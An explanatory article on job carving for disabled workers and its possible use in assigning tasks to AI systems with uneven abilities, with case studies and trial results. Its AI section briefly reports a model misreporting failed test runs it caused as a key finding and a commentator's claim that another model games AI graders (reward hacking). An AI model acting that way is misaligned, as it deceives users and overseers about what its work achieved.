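# Job carving and the deployment of AI systems with uneven abilities

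## Uneven skills in people and in AI systems

Job carving means making a job for a particular person from some of the tasks in an existing job. Employment specialists use it mainly for disabled people who can do part of a job well but could not get or keep the whole job. *Job carving and job design*, a guide from the British Association for Supported Employment (BASE), gives the example of a garage. Its mechanics' work includes checking the oil, screen washers and lights during a service, then washing and valeting the car. The garage can combine these tasks, which don't require a mechanic's training, into a job for someone else and give the mechanics more time for technical work.

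Definitions of job carving vary slightly. BASE calls the garage example "job design" and uses "job carving" only when a person can do most of a role and colleagues take over the rest. The US Department of Labor defines a carved job description as one with "one or more, but not all" of the original job's tasks, which covers both. *Creative Job Development*, a guide from the University of Minnesota's Institute on Community Integration, distinguishes carving from job creation, which starts from an employer's unmet needs, and from job sharing, in which two or more people divide one job by their strengths.

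Job carving exists because some people are much better at some tasks than at others. A person with an uneven, or "spiky", skill profile might file documents faster and more accurately than anyone else in an office but be unable to handle a phone call from an angry client. A standard job description combines the two tasks, so the person's difficulty with calls also keeps them out of the filing work. SWTCIE Illinois' *Customized Employment At A Glance* (2023) describes this problem among people who need customized employment, a form of help in which one person and one employer negotiate the job itself. These people usually cannot do every duty in an existing job description, which excludes them from most ordinary jobs. A job that does fit can look ordinary. Simon Ho, an autistic administrative assistant at a San Francisco law firm, handles the mail and the filing and responds to attorneys'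 requests. These tasks use many of his strengths, according to the US Department of Labor's *Defining Customized Employment*.

### Jaggedness

AI systems are also uneven, and their uneven performance across tasks that people judge to be similarly difficult is called jaggedness. The word entered the field in 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" after an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some tasks and hurt their performance on others that looked similar. Metz (2026) recounts in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024. Karpathy contrasted AI with the human brain, where many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. That is a reasonable description of most people, but job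 carving is for people whose abilities don't follow this pattern.

Jaggedness is always relative to what people find hard. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines it in terms of "nonintuitive" strengths and weaknesses compared with human performance. People find it easy to count cups, for example, so they expect it to be easy for a system that can do advanced mathematics.

The newest AI models still have uneven skills. AI's recent record in mathematics includes formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Yet several models of the same generation answer incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis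 and colleagues, 2026) includes that question among 544 short ones that people can answer without special knowledge, and reports results for 18 recent models. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, did best, with 97.8% right at a single attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4%. Across all 18 models, about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting a cluster of objects or following an arrow to the wrong place.

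Individual human raters answered 90.8% of the exam's 136 original questions correctly, a lower score than either of those two models achieved on the full 544, which include three close variants of each original. The best models therefore made errors no more often than people, but on different types of question. Across 19 types, the models tended to do worse where people did better (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest types for people and the hardest for the models. The questions were chosen because somewhat older models got them wrong, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use, but the reversal is hard to dismiss. For anyone dividing work between people and AI, the types of task each gets wrong matter at least as much as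 the number of errors.

Longer work can reveal a different gap, between producing skilled work and identifying its faults. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to reconstruct a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He reports that the model produced a website covering 35 major works, annotated from Auden's published scholarship, which he thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model wrote confident readings of the poems without consulting what Auden had said about them. The model identified none of these faults itself, though it fixed each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. This was one user's trial of one model, and Mollick was unsure whether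 to blame the AI, a difference in taste or his own instructions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested the same thing more systematically by giving models its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard Epoch sets for employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the grading criteria on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks needing judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its test runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

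Mollick writes that jaggedness is no longer about simple errors. That seems truer of text than of pictures, given the coffee mugs, and least true of physical tasks. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests how well models direct robots that must search, inspect and test things. Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, failed most episodes, although they could reliably carry out the physical actions once they were given the hidden information. The models tested are one step behind the newest.

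Such examples go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Metz reported that leading systems had failed to master any puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to figures from the test's organizers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, among the more durable human advantages, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on it.

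Ability profiles also differ between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on Epoch AI's indices, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A division of work that suits one model may not suit a competitor or a successor.

### Where the unevenness comes from

One proposed cause is uneven training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows how this works in a language model small enough to inspect. He trained the model, which has the same basic design as the one behind ChatGPT, on a million worked solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 scrambled boards but failed on a board one move from completion.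 When given a board already in order, it made several moves and then tried to shift a tile that could not move. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

The starting positions explain this. Bhatia drew the training boards at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none that close. Every worked solution passes through nearly finished boards, but the model had little or no practice starting from one, a difference that is trivial to a person.

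Large models learn from a far broader collection of text, but it also has gaps. As Metz notes, the internet records much of what people do on computers and rather little of what happens in the physical world. The demands of the training task may matter too. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a prediction that depended on only one of five sums in the input. Afterwards, a simple statistical method could recover the needed sum from the network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but the other four only 5–10% of the time. Tsiokos writes that it remains to be tested whether anything similar happens in large systems.

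The economist Joshua Gans has worked out what patchy coverage means for a user. In Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, tasks lie along a line and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. Between two neighbouring points, *a* and *b*, it has to interpolate, and its expected squared error at a task *x* is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

This is zero at either end of the gap, largest in the middle, and on average one-sixth of the gap's length. A user's task is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. An average score therefore overstates how well the system will perform on users'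 tasks.

In this model, more training improves performance but does not make it even. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. This may be why new surprises keep turning up even though users have seen weaknesses close in successive models. Gans reasons about incomplete coverage from deliberately simple assumptions and does not measure any actual AI system.

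The other main proposed cause is a later stage of training called reinforcement learning. A model attempts thousands of problems, and the training strengthens whatever methods led to right answers. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It works less well in creative writing or philosophy, where people disagree about what counts as good. Epoch's results fit this account, since the models did better at coding than at judgment.

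This explanation is incomplete, though, because a question about how many mugs lack steam also has a right answer. Kelly and colleagues found that reducing how much one of Google's models reasoned before answering lowered its consistency score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions. More reasoning does little for a model that has misread the picture. That points back to the training data or to the way models process images, but the experiment does not separate the two.

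### Capability, reliability and conduct

An AI system can fail at a job because of its capability, reliability or conduct. Suppose a company uses one to match suppliers' invoices to delivery notes. If the system cannot read handwriting, however often it tries, it lacks a capability. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when a task is repeated or slightly varied. A system that reads the same handwritten note correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth has the capability but is unreliable. Conduct is whether the system does what its users asked, within the limits they set, and reports the result honestly. A system that marks an invoice as matched without opening the delivery note fails on conduct, even if it could have matched the two correctly.

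An AI system's reliability can fall well short of its capability. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers to four closely related versions of each question, four times each, GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 97.8% to 92.4% and Claude Fable 5.2's from 93.4% to 73.7%. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, warns public bodies against treating excellent benchmark results as proof that a system will be reliable in an institution.

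The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. He also describes it as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. This is one critic's view, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

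The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An employer can keep a system away from tasks it cannot do, and can check or repeat work that is usually right. Poor conduct is harder to contain, because checking is less effective when a system aims to satisfy the checker. Job carving starts from what a person can do well, so it applies most directly to capability.

### Dividing the work

Three terms describe how an organization can give an AI system part of a job. A task boundary defines what the system may do and under which conditions. The invoice system, for example, might handle only typed invoices under £500 from existing suppliers. A human backstop is a person who checks the system's work, takes over from it or receives the cases it passes on. For invoices, this might be an accounts clerk. Escalation means passing a case from the system to a human, such as sending a handwritten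 invoice to the clerk.

The first of these has a counterpart in the garage, where somebody also had to decide which tasks belonged to the new job and which stayed with the mechanics. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that AI will automate some of the tasks in most jobs and leave others. Choosing which tasks to give it is harder. Gans's model suggests that choosing well matters a lot, because a user who knows where a system is reliable can use it there and avoid it elsewhere, and so get value from a system that a user without that knowledge would be right to refuse. It also suggests that learning where the system is reliable through experience is slow when the range of tasks is wide.

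Job carvers have to learn what each new client does well and build a job from it. No study appears to have directly tested whether a method that fits jobs to people with uneven skills can also fit tasks to AI systems with uneven abilities. Any answer has to draw on supported employment (help for disabled people to get and keep ordinary paid work), attempts to measure what AI systems can do, human factors research on how people work with machines, and the record of AI systems already in use. The comparison is between methods of dividing work and implies no likeness between disabled people and machines.

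## Carving one job: the energy auditor's assistant

A home energy auditor visits houses to work out how their owners could use less energy. In a worked example that Sheila Fesko wrote for the Institute on Community Integration's guide, one auditor likes running the tests and talking to customers, but he also has to measure rooms and copy data from appliance labels. Each audit takes him half a day, and he has a backlog of customers. One of his customers, Sonia, is a job developer, someone who finds and negotiates jobs for disabled people. She is working with Carmen, a young woman with an intellectual disability who can copy printed information, likes to write and draw, and works best with a consistent routine. Carmen does not speak, but she has worked well with a partner at an auto supply store.

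Sonia negotiates a job in which Carmen does the measuring and copying. Four months later, Carmen is happy, the auditor completes three audits a day and customers are more satisfied. Fesko, who works on a training course for employment professionals, wrote this to teach the method, so it is not evidence that carving usually turns out so well. The gain is only about one audit a day, because at half a day each the auditor was already doing about two. Fesko does not give Carmen's wages or the price of an audit, so it is unclear whether the extra audit would pay for a second worker.

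### Discovery

Sonia notices the match because she already knows what Carmen can do. In customized employment, this knowledge comes from discovery, the first stage, in which a specialist observes a person in real settings to learn what they can do. *Defining customized employment as an evidence-based practice* (Inge, Graham and colleagues, 2018) identified 12 practices from focus groups with 28 professionals, half of them nationally known experts and half practitioners whom the experts had recommended. Eleven of the practices concern learning about the job seeker or about businesses that might suit them, and only the last concerns negotiating a job.

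The professionals insisted on meeting people outside the office, preferably at home. One visited a man with significant physical disabilities, who used a wheelchair and a communication device, and noticed some well-made wooden puzzles. The visitor asked whether he collected them. The man said he made them with a jigsaw in the garage, then showed that he could use it safely. Nobody had mentioned his woodworking when discussing his skills.

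Observation can also correct an overly favourable impression. Another job seeker wanted to repair small engines and could talk about it at length, but a 20-minute visit to a repair business showed that he had never picked up a screwdriver. He had watched people do repairs on television. An office interview could easily have misjudged both men.

Sometimes the specialist doesn't know enough to judge a person's skill. One man took computers apart at home and put them back together, but the specialist watching couldn't tell whether he did it correctly. A technician who built computers worked beside him for a couple of hours and confirmed that he had some skill. People also don't always want to do what they are good at. One woman painted with her mouth, and everyone who knew her thought she should be an artist, but she didn't want to be one.

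These stories come from people who practise and teach the method and probably remember its successes best. Inge and colleagues call for randomized trials. They cite a 31-site US program in which 44.8% of participants found ordinary paid jobs, but the program had no comparison group.

### From a workplace to a list of tasks

Once Sonia has Carmen in mind, she needs to understand the auditor's work. Fesko recommends starting with an informational interview, in which the job developer asks how the business runs and where it has problems. The job developer then tours the business, looking for rush times, overflowing inboxes, occasional tasks, and skilled staff doing work that keeps them from what earns the company money. The auditor's measuring is an example of the last.

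Fesko advises against using the interview to promote a particular job seeker. The practitioners who spoke to Inge and colleagues also used the interview to learn about the business, but they chose the business with one person in mind. One explained that when their agency had looked for jobs first, staff offered each job to whoever on their list seemed most skilled, and that person always got it. People with fewer obvious skills presumably kept waiting.

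The job developer then writes a task list, which should describe tasks as they occur at that workplace. Fesko considers "photocopying" too vague and suggests "photocopying invoices to be sent out for payment." A general label can hide the part of a task that a person finds hard. "Measuring" might mean reading fractions of an inch from a tape or copying a number from a screen, and Carmen's known strength is copying. With a specific description, the employer also knows which work will get done.

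Sonia chooses tools that use this difference. She suggests a digital tape measure, which turns measuring a room into copying a number from a display, and a checklist for the appliance data. Carmen's job therefore depends on changing how the tasks are done as well as on choosing the right ones.

Carmen's job is an example of job carving because all of her tasks come from the auditor's existing job. One of Inge and colleagues' experts described something closer to job creation. A church wanted to transfer its historical records to a computer, and the pastor didn't mind how long it took. He hired a woman who could do data entry, but only very slowly. She started at 10 hours a week and later worked 20. Under job sharing, the energy company might have hired two people for one auditor's post.

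### Negotiation and the law

Sonia and the employer still have to agree on the terms Fesko lists: which tasks Carmen will do, her hours, how much work the employer expects each day, her pay, the accommodations and support she will need, and how the arrangement will help the business. The last item matters most to Sonia's case, because US law would probably not require the company to create the job.

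The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for qualified disabled workers unless this would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense. What counts as reasonable depends partly on whether a duty is an essential function, meaning a fundamental duty of the job, or a marginal one. A qualified worker can perform the essential functions, with or without an accommodation. According to the *Enforcement Guidance on Reasonable Accommodation and Undue Hardship under the ADA* (2002) from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces this part of the act, an employer does not have to eliminate an essential function or lower a production standard that applies to everyone, although it may choose to do either.

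An employer may have to reassign marginal functions when a disability prevents someone from doing them. The EEOC gives the example of an office cleaner with a prosthetic leg who can do all his essential work but cannot sweep the steps. His employer may give that task to a colleague and have him take on one of the colleague's marginal tasks in exchange. Checking identity cards is generally an essential function for a security guard, according to the EEOC's *Job Restructuring*, so an employer need not give that task to someone else when poor sight prevents a guard from doing it.

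It isn't always obvious which duties are essential. The EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA* list several kinds of evidence, including the employer's judgment, any job description written before the employer advertised the post, the time a worker spends on the task, the consequences of leaving it out and the experience of people who have done the job. Under the regulations, a function may be essential because the job exists to perform it, or because few other employees are available to do it. The same task could therefore be marginal in a large team and essential in a small one.

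The evidence on whether measuring is an essential function of the energy auditor's job is mixed. He regards it as a distraction from his real work, but it takes up a lot of his time. If Carmen cannot run the technical tests, she is not qualified for the auditor's job under the ADA, and the company has no duty to carve a new job out of it. If the company does so anyway, the ADA applies to the new job. Measuring and copying would presumably be its essential functions, and the company might have to provide the digital tape measure if Carmen needed it to perform them.

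Job carving can go further than the law requires by removing even the essential functions of an existing job. This is why job developers work so hard to find out what the employer would gain.

### Learning the job before teaching it

After the employer agrees, Carmen still has to learn the job. Fesko doesn't cover this training, but *Job Analysis* (Callahan and Mast, 2004) gives a 17-step procedure for preparing it. Much of the work is done by a job coach, a specialist who trains and supports the worker on site. Callahan and Mast call this person an employment facilitator.

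The coach visits the workplace for at least half a day, and ideally for one or two days, before the new worker starts. They watch how current employees do each task, ask someone there to teach it to them, and then do the most critical tasks themselves until they have a feel for the job. The coach writes down the steps only after doing this. The steps should follow the company's usual method unless the worker needs something different, and the employer has to approve them.

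Callahan and Mast divide the work into three kinds of routine. Core routines repeat throughout the day, as copying appliance labels would for Carmen. Episodic routines come up a few times a shift or a few times a week, and are often harder to learn because so much time passes between them. Job-related routines are things the employer doesn't explicitly ask for but a worker needs to get right. For Carmen, these might include being ready when the auditor arrives and knocking before entering a customer's bedroom. Trainers often ignore this third group, although workers are more likely to have trouble with it than with core routines, and many disabled workers lose their jobs because nobody helped them with it.

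Some of these expectations are specific to one workplace. A worker can sit down after finishing a certain amount of work at one company, but could be fired for doing so at another. Staff may have to watch the clock for their coffee break in one place and listen for a buzzer in another. A coach who knew only the general job title would miss these differences.

Some experts have objected that a formal analysis by an outsider makes the job artificial, and that the company should train a disabled worker as it trains anyone else. Callahan and Mast agree that the company's own methods should come first. But they argue that many people with severe disabilities need more help than employers normally offer, and that a written analysis lets the worker, the family, the employer and the funder hold the coach to account.

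### Marc Gold and the bicycle brake

Callahan and Mast wrote their guide at Marc Gold & Associates, named after a man who changed many people's ideas about who could learn a job. Gold started as a special education teacher in Los Angeles. From 1967, he and his staff taught hundreds of people with intellectual disabilities to assemble a bicycle brake. He chose the brake only because it was complicated to assemble, and he wanted to find out how to teach people who found learning very difficult.

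In the film *Try Another Way*, Gold demonstrates his method with several learners from institutions. He says very little. When a learner puts a part in the wrong way round, he says "try another way" or moves their fingers into position. If they make further mistakes, he gives less help each time, though always enough for them to solve the problem. When a young woman called Barbara looks up at him, he doesn't look back, because he wants her to concentrate on the brake.

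Gold used so few words because, as he argues in *Feedback General Issues*, teachers had tried to teach everything through language, which shut out anyone who had difficulty with it. To teach someone to sew on a button, he would first teach the movements and then the words "needle" and "thread". His approach might suit Carmen, although a person who doesn't speak may still understand a great deal.

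After training, two of the learners in the film assembled brakes for an hour a day over ten days. Eugene was 29, had lived in an institution since he was eight, and had an IQ score of 32. He made 130 brakes and got six wrong, an error rate of 4.6%. The factory that used to make the brakes had an error rate of 6%. Barbara was 19 and had a recorded IQ of 11. She made 110 brakes and got four wrong. Gold also reports that IQ scores bore no relation to performance on these tasks across all his data.

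The method's inventor gave this demonstration without a comparison group that learned in some other way. Gold does not give the factory workers' speed, so the error rates alone don't establish that Eugene could have held a factory job. But two people are enough to disprove the claim that nobody with such low scores can learn complex assembly. Gold's learners all had intellectual disabilities, and their IQ scores were no use for predicting which of them would learn the task. We can infer little from this about IQ in the wider population.

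Gold concluded that when people failed to learn, their teachers should look first at the teaching, which complicates discovery. The young man who had never held a screwdriver did not yet know how to repair an engine, and the specialist decided against building a job around engine repair. By Gold's reasoning, the visit did not establish whether he could learn it. In practice, a job developer has to build on present strengths and also judge which gaps training could close. *Customizing Employment*, a toolkit for families from the University of Connecticut Center for Excellence in Developmental Disabilities, suggests dividing the tasks in a possible job into those the person can do, those they would need to learn and those they probably won't learn.

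Later teaching studies measured results more carefully but had very few participants. *Teaching janitorial skills to the mentally retarded*, whose title uses a term now considered offensive, describes teaching six adolescents to clean a restroom. The researchers broke the work into six subtasks and more than 161 responses. For most of these, they started with the least direct of four prompts and gave more help only as needed. The students learned quickly, retained the skills and could use them in a second restroom.

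The systematic review *The Effectiveness of Rehabilitation Interventions on the Employment and Functioning* summarizes a similar study by Simmons and Flexer at a restaurant and hotel, where an employment specialist trained two women on site to clean a restroom. Before training, they did between 13% and 54% of the steps independently, depending on the woman and the phase of the work. With training, they did between 81% and 92%. A test before the training would have made both women look unsuited to the job.

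In a handbook on supported employment, Wehman, Brooke and colleagues count Gold's work among the key events of the 1970s that shaped the field. Until then, the prevailing view was that people with significant disabilities had to be cured or trained before they could work. Supported employment is based on the presumption that everyone can work, and it provides training and support on the job.

### The job coach and fading

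The job coach has to decide, moment by moment, how much help to give. A trainer in Gold's film on feedback explains that a coach who helps too much ends up doing the work for the person, and one who helps too little leaves the person not knowing what to do. The coach plans to withdraw support as the worker improves and shows that they can manage without it, which is called fading.

Gold's brake assemblers went through a similar process, moving on to production only after they reached a set standard in training. From then on, they judged for themselves whether a part was in the right place. The evidence for withdrawing help was their performance on the same task, which is stronger evidence than a score on a general test or a fixed number of weeks in the job.

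A worker can still have support after the job coach fades. In the Connecticut toolkit's account of customized employment, the coach teaches other employees how to support the new worker, and teaches the worker directly only when necessary. Co-workers, supervisors and sometimes regular customers then help when needed. For Carmen, the obvious person to help is the auditor, who goes to the same houses and depends on her measurements.

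How much of this a co-worker can take on depends on the task. Callahan and Mast point out that people may learn core routines sooner because they repeat them so often, but that teaching those routines takes long stretches of direct supervision. A coach can spare that time more easily than a co-worker with their own work to do. An episodic task may take longer to learn, but helping with it takes only a few minutes of a co-worker's time now and then.

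The Connecticut toolkit also has job coaches return when the worker must learn something new, such as a different system for clocking in, or when a specific problem arises. If the energy company replaced its paper checklist with a tablet, Carmen might need her coach again for a few days, even after months of working well without coaching.

Participants in Inge and colleagues' focus groups hardly mentioned this stage. One expert worried that the field was focusing on discovery and negotiation while neglecting how to help people become independent at work. That omission seems serious, because a well-designed job can still fail if nobody teaches the worker to do it.

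### Carving jobs at a university hospital

Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), the largest employer in Portland, has tried to carve jobs for more than one person at a time. According to OHSU's *Job Carving Program History*, the university set up an advisory council in 2015 in response to federal goals for employing disabled people. The council brought together managers, job coaches and disability organizations, and has since grown from 15 members to more than 190.

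Three departments joined a pilot in 2016. To write the job descriptions, OHSU asked what work was not getting done because staff had other priorities. In patient transportation, the new employees look after the supply of pillows and hovermatts, which are inflatable mattresses for moving patients. At the dental school, they manage inventory for the team that sterilizes surgical instruments, and elsewhere they keep public areas clean. By Fesko's definitions, building a job from neglected work is closer to job creation than to job carving. But OHSU says it extracts tasks from existing positions, and both descriptions may be accurate if the neglected tasks were already part of someone's job.

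The bigger difference from Carmen's case is that OHSU created the job before it knew who would do it. Instead of negotiating a separate job around each person, OHSU, which has a unionized workforce, created a new job classification, the Support Services Aide, and then recruited candidates through outside agencies. Some of Inge and colleagues' participants would object that this order makes the process employer-driven, but it saves managers from having to start from scratch with each new employee.

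A standard job also comes with standard hours. OHSU set them at 16 a week to protect employees' disability benefits, whereas the woman at the church was able to double hers from 10 to 20. OHSU relies more on job coaches to fit the work to each person. Every candidate must have a job developer and a coach, and the university has brought in more than 50 coaches from outside agencies. Its history of the program describes the resources involved, including salaries and many hours of staff time, but doesn't report how many aides OHSU has hired or how long they have stayed.

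## The Spanish trial: does fitting the job to the person work?

Carmen's job is a teaching example, and even true success stories don't show whether the same people would have found work with ordinary help. A randomized trial can show this, because chance decides who gets which kind of help, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. *Disability and Labor Inclusion* (Bentolila and Domenella, 2025) reports such a trial, with 512 people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in Spain. In 2022, 23.8% of working-age people with intellectual disabilities there had a job, compared with 68.1% of the general population.

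### Two kinds of help

Plena inclusión, a Spanish confederation of non-profits, provided the help through 44 local organizations. Nearly all the participants were between 21 and 50, had no higher education, and were unemployed or working less than 20 hours a week. For 11 months from September 2022, 259 of them received customized employment and 253 received ordinary supported employment. Nobody went without help, because the organizers thought it wrong to withhold it. The trial therefore measures the difference between the two services, not how much either achieves compared with no help.

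Caseworkers giving ordinary support look for companies with vacancies and place each person in a post with tasks that person can probably manage. In customized employment, caseworkers start with discovery and then negotiate a post to fit the person. To keep the two methods separate, 62 caseworkers gave ordinary support and another 72, who had to pass an exam in the new method, gave customized support.

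The customized group also got far more attention. By the summer of 2023, their caseworkers had held about nine more interviews with each person and five more with the family than caseworkers in the control group, and had contacted six more organizations. Caseworkers in the control group reported almost no such contact, averaging fewer than one interview for every ten people in the first follow-up survey. Either ordinary support involved very little contact, or the survey missed much of what ordinary support involved because its questions followed the steps of customized employment. If contact was that rare, the trial compared very different amounts of help as well as different methods.

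### Jobs and hours

Caseworkers reported on employment in three follow-up surveys, two during the program and one in December 2023, five months after it ended. The table gives the customized group's lead over the control group, adjusted for initial differences between the groups. A dagger marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the two methods worked equally well.

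| Outcome | Jan–Feb 2023 | June–July 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job (percentage points) | −1 | +7 | +3 |
| Paid hours per week | −0.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Contracts in past 12 months | −0.04 | +0.11† | +0.15† |
| Training in ordinary settings in past 12 months (percentage points) | +10 | +12 | +23† |
| Unpaid internships in past 12 months | −0.01 | +0.14 | +0.43† |
| Volunteering in past 12 months (percentage points) | +11† | +20† | +16† |
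| Social inclusion (standard deviations) | +0.78† | +0.94† | +0.78† |
| Well-being (standard deviations) | +0.09 | +0.31† | +0.21† |

The gain of 7 percentage points in employment may be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods worked equally well, was 0.08. Many researchers want a p-value below 0.05, although Bentolila and Domenella use a threshold of 0.10.

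The groups also differed by chance at the start, when 20% of the control group had jobs but only 10% of the customized group did. The researchers adjusted for this and repeated the analysis using only people who began without a job. In the text, they report an employment gain of 11 points for these people, which would make the result stronger. But their table shows a gain of 6 points with a p-value of 0.11, so the researchers appear to have reported the p-value as the gain. The gain in weekly hours was larger in this group than in the full sample, at 2.3 compared with 1.4.

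By December, the lead in employment had shrunk to 3 points and the lead in hours had disappeared. Bentolila and Domenella infer that customized employment would need to be permanent to keep its effect, but their own estimates suggest that the control group caught up. Between the summer and December, the control group's average working week grew by about 1.7 hours, counting people without jobs as working none, while the customized group's hardly changed. Customized employment may have got people into work sooner without getting more of them into work in the end.

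The leads in contracts, training and internships lasted until December, but those questions covered the previous 12 months, so a person whose only contract ended in May would still have counted. Only the questions about current employment and hours measured how people were doing after the program, and the groups no longer clearly differed on those.

### The Social Security records

The researchers also checked Spain's Social Security records, which list every registered job. They found no significant effect on whether people were employed, how many contracts they had or how many days they worked. The few differences they found were small. During the program, for example, the customized group was 4 percentage points more likely to work in education, and its spells of employment were shorter.

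This matters because the survey figures came from caseworkers, who knew which method they were using. Those in the customized group had also just trained in it, and may have been inclined to see it succeed. The records don't depend on anyone's opinion of the method. The two sources diverged only after the program began. Before that, about 15% of participants were in work according to caseworkers and 16% according to the records.

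Bentolila and Domenella offer two possible explanations. The survey may contain errors, in which case some of the gain isn't real. Or the additional jobs may have been informal, so employers didn't register them. Informal jobs would be a poor result for a service meant to get people ordinary paid work, and they are hard to reconcile with the survey, which asked whether each person had a labour contract. A third possibility is that customized employment had a real effect too small for a trial of this size to detect reliably. Whatever the explanation, the trial did not establish a lasting gain in employment.

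### Social inclusion and well-being

The results for social inclusion are much clearer. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.78 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of the group above about 78% of it.

Some of this gain comes from the program's own activities. The inclusion score combines the new places a person visited for employment, the new people they met through it, their satisfaction with relationships at work or in the job search, and how visible they were to people without intellectual disabilities. A caseworker who takes someone to four unfamiliar companies may raise that person's score even if none of the companies offers a job.

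The gain still has some value. In a Spanish survey from 2020, 43% of people with intellectual disabilities reported no social contact with friends, neighbours or acquaintances in the past year. The trial counted a new relationship only if the two people stayed in touch at least once a month. The gain was also larger for people with more severe disabilities, at 1.01 standard deviations in the first follow-up survey compared with 0.57 for the others.

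The gains in well-being were smaller, but the questions had less to do with the program's activities. They covered self-esteem, happiness, satisfaction with life and control over it, and the researchers combined answers from participants, families and caseworkers. Of the three groups, caseworkers reported the most improvement in whether participants felt valued and satisfied, and families reported the least. The caseworkers' enthusiasm probably raised these figures somewhat too.

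### The Virginia trial and the wider evidence

A team at Virginia Commonwealth University published a randomized trial of customized employment in 2024, before Bentolila and Domenella described their own results as the first causal evidence on the method. They cited a 2023 review that had found no randomized trials. The Spanish trial may still be the first to compare customized employment directly with supported employment.

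In the Virginia trial, Inge, Wehman and colleagues (2024) compared customized employment with the usual services for young people with intellectual and developmental disabilities moving from school into adult life. Specialists used discovery instead of formal assessments, according to Virginia Commonwealth University's *Customized Employment Case Study #2*. Randy, one of the young people the university describes, had tutored children for about six hours a week in his last year at school and helped in a charity's thrift store. His specialist began by asking the organizations he had worked for about his interests and skills, according to the university's *Customized Employment Case Study #5*.

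The customized group was significantly more likely to get an ordinary paid job. Wages were similar in the two groups, but the control group worked more hours a week. Perhaps the people who found jobs through the usual services were those who needed the least support and could work the longest hours. Jobs negotiated around one person may also tend to offer fewer hours. Neither trial found that customized employment led to a lasting increase in hours.

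Most of the remaining evidence is descriptive. In *Employing Strength*, Christianson-Barker, Franzius and colleagues (2025) found 57 relevant papers published since 2010. Twenty were qualitative studies, based on material such as interviews. Another 14 mixed qualitative and quantitative methods, 12 were reviews, and 11 were purely quantitative. Two universities, Virginia Commonwealth and Utah State, produced 40% of the papers. Researchers who study customized employment often also develop it and train others to use it, so a trial by economists in Spain is a useful addition despite its flaws.

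Christianson-Barker and colleagues wanted to map the field, so they did not grade the quality of the papers. They report that the literature links customized employment to better job outcomes and more independence, but that services deliver it inconsistently and it may take more time and money than other kinds of supported employment. Neither trial establishes whether the results justify the time and money.

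### A package of support

Both trials tested a package of support. In Spain, it included discovery, a search for suitable companies, negotiation and help on the job, as well as newly trained caseworkers and many more hours of their time. The surveys counted interviews, visits and lists of companies, but not how many employers had changed the tasks in a job. Some participants may have found ordinary vacancies because someone was finally searching hard on their behalf.

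In the summer of 2023, participants whose families had been less involved in their employment were 9 percentage points more likely to have a job than similar people in the control group, and worked 3.9 more hours a week. Participants with highly involved families showed no measurable gain in either. Bentolila and Domenella suggest that caseworkers were making up for missing family help. If so, persistence and personal contacts may account for much of the effect, since relatives can provide both without redesigning anyone's job.

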